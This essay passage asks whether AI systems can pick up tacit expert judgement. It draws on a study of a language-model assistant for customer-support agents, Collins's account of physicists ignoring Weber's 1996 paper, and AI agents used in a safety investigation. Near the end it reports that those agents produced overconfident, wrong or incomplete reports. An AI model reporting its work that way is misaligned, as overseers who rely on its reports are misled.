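Software can pick up patterns that experts have never described. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a large business-software company that gave some of its customer-support agents an assistant built on a language model. The assistant read the agent's chat with a customer and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats, along with each chat's outcome and whether the agent was a top performer.

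The company introduced the assistant to different agents at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could use records for 5,172 agents to compare those who had it with those who were still waiting. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% for the less skilled and less experienced. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

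Two further results suggest that agents were learning the methods of skilled colleagues they had never met. Weaker agents began to write more like the strongest ones. When the software broke down, agents who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, particularly those who had followed its suggestions closely.

This is good evidence that a host can acquire some tacit skill without moving anyone. But customer support suits the method unusually well. A chat ends within the hour, and the company soon knows whether it solved the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had about three million chats to analyse. A research group that criticises ten results a year would produce only 100 examples in a decade, and it might take that long to find out which criticisms were right. A language model would also have learned much from published science, but it would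 still have few examples of the judgement that made the group worth copying.

The software also copies the behaviour its makers count as success. The support company scored its agents on speed and customer satisfaction. A developer that trained a software research assistant on projects its managers had praised might spread the habits of people who finish on time. It would acquire only those of the original team's values that had happened to earn praise.

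Harry Collins has long argued that some expert judgement is never written down, and one of his examples shows what software might miss. Joseph Weber, an American physicist, claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves. Within a few years most of his colleagues had decided he was wrong. In 1996 he published another paper in a scientific journal, which reported a link between his detector's signals and bursts of gamma rays from space. In *Are We All Scientific Experts Now?* (2014), Collins recalled that physicists in the field ignored it.

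The paper looked respectable to a reader who knew only the published literature, and there was little published criticism of it because nobody thought it worth refuting. People in the field knew from years of conversation that they could ignore it. A language model trained only on journals would be in the same position as that reader. Today's models could have learned the story from Collins's books, so asking one about a paper that specialists are currently ignoring and have not yet written about would be a better test than asking about Weber.

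AI systems already do some safety research. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days in total at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quoted their admission that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, wrote that the agents' reports often left out important details, or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

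The investigators noticed these faults because they could do the work themselves. Newer systems will probably make fewer mistakes, but an organisation that bought one because it lacked people with those skills would be no better at judging the system's reports than at judging job candidates.
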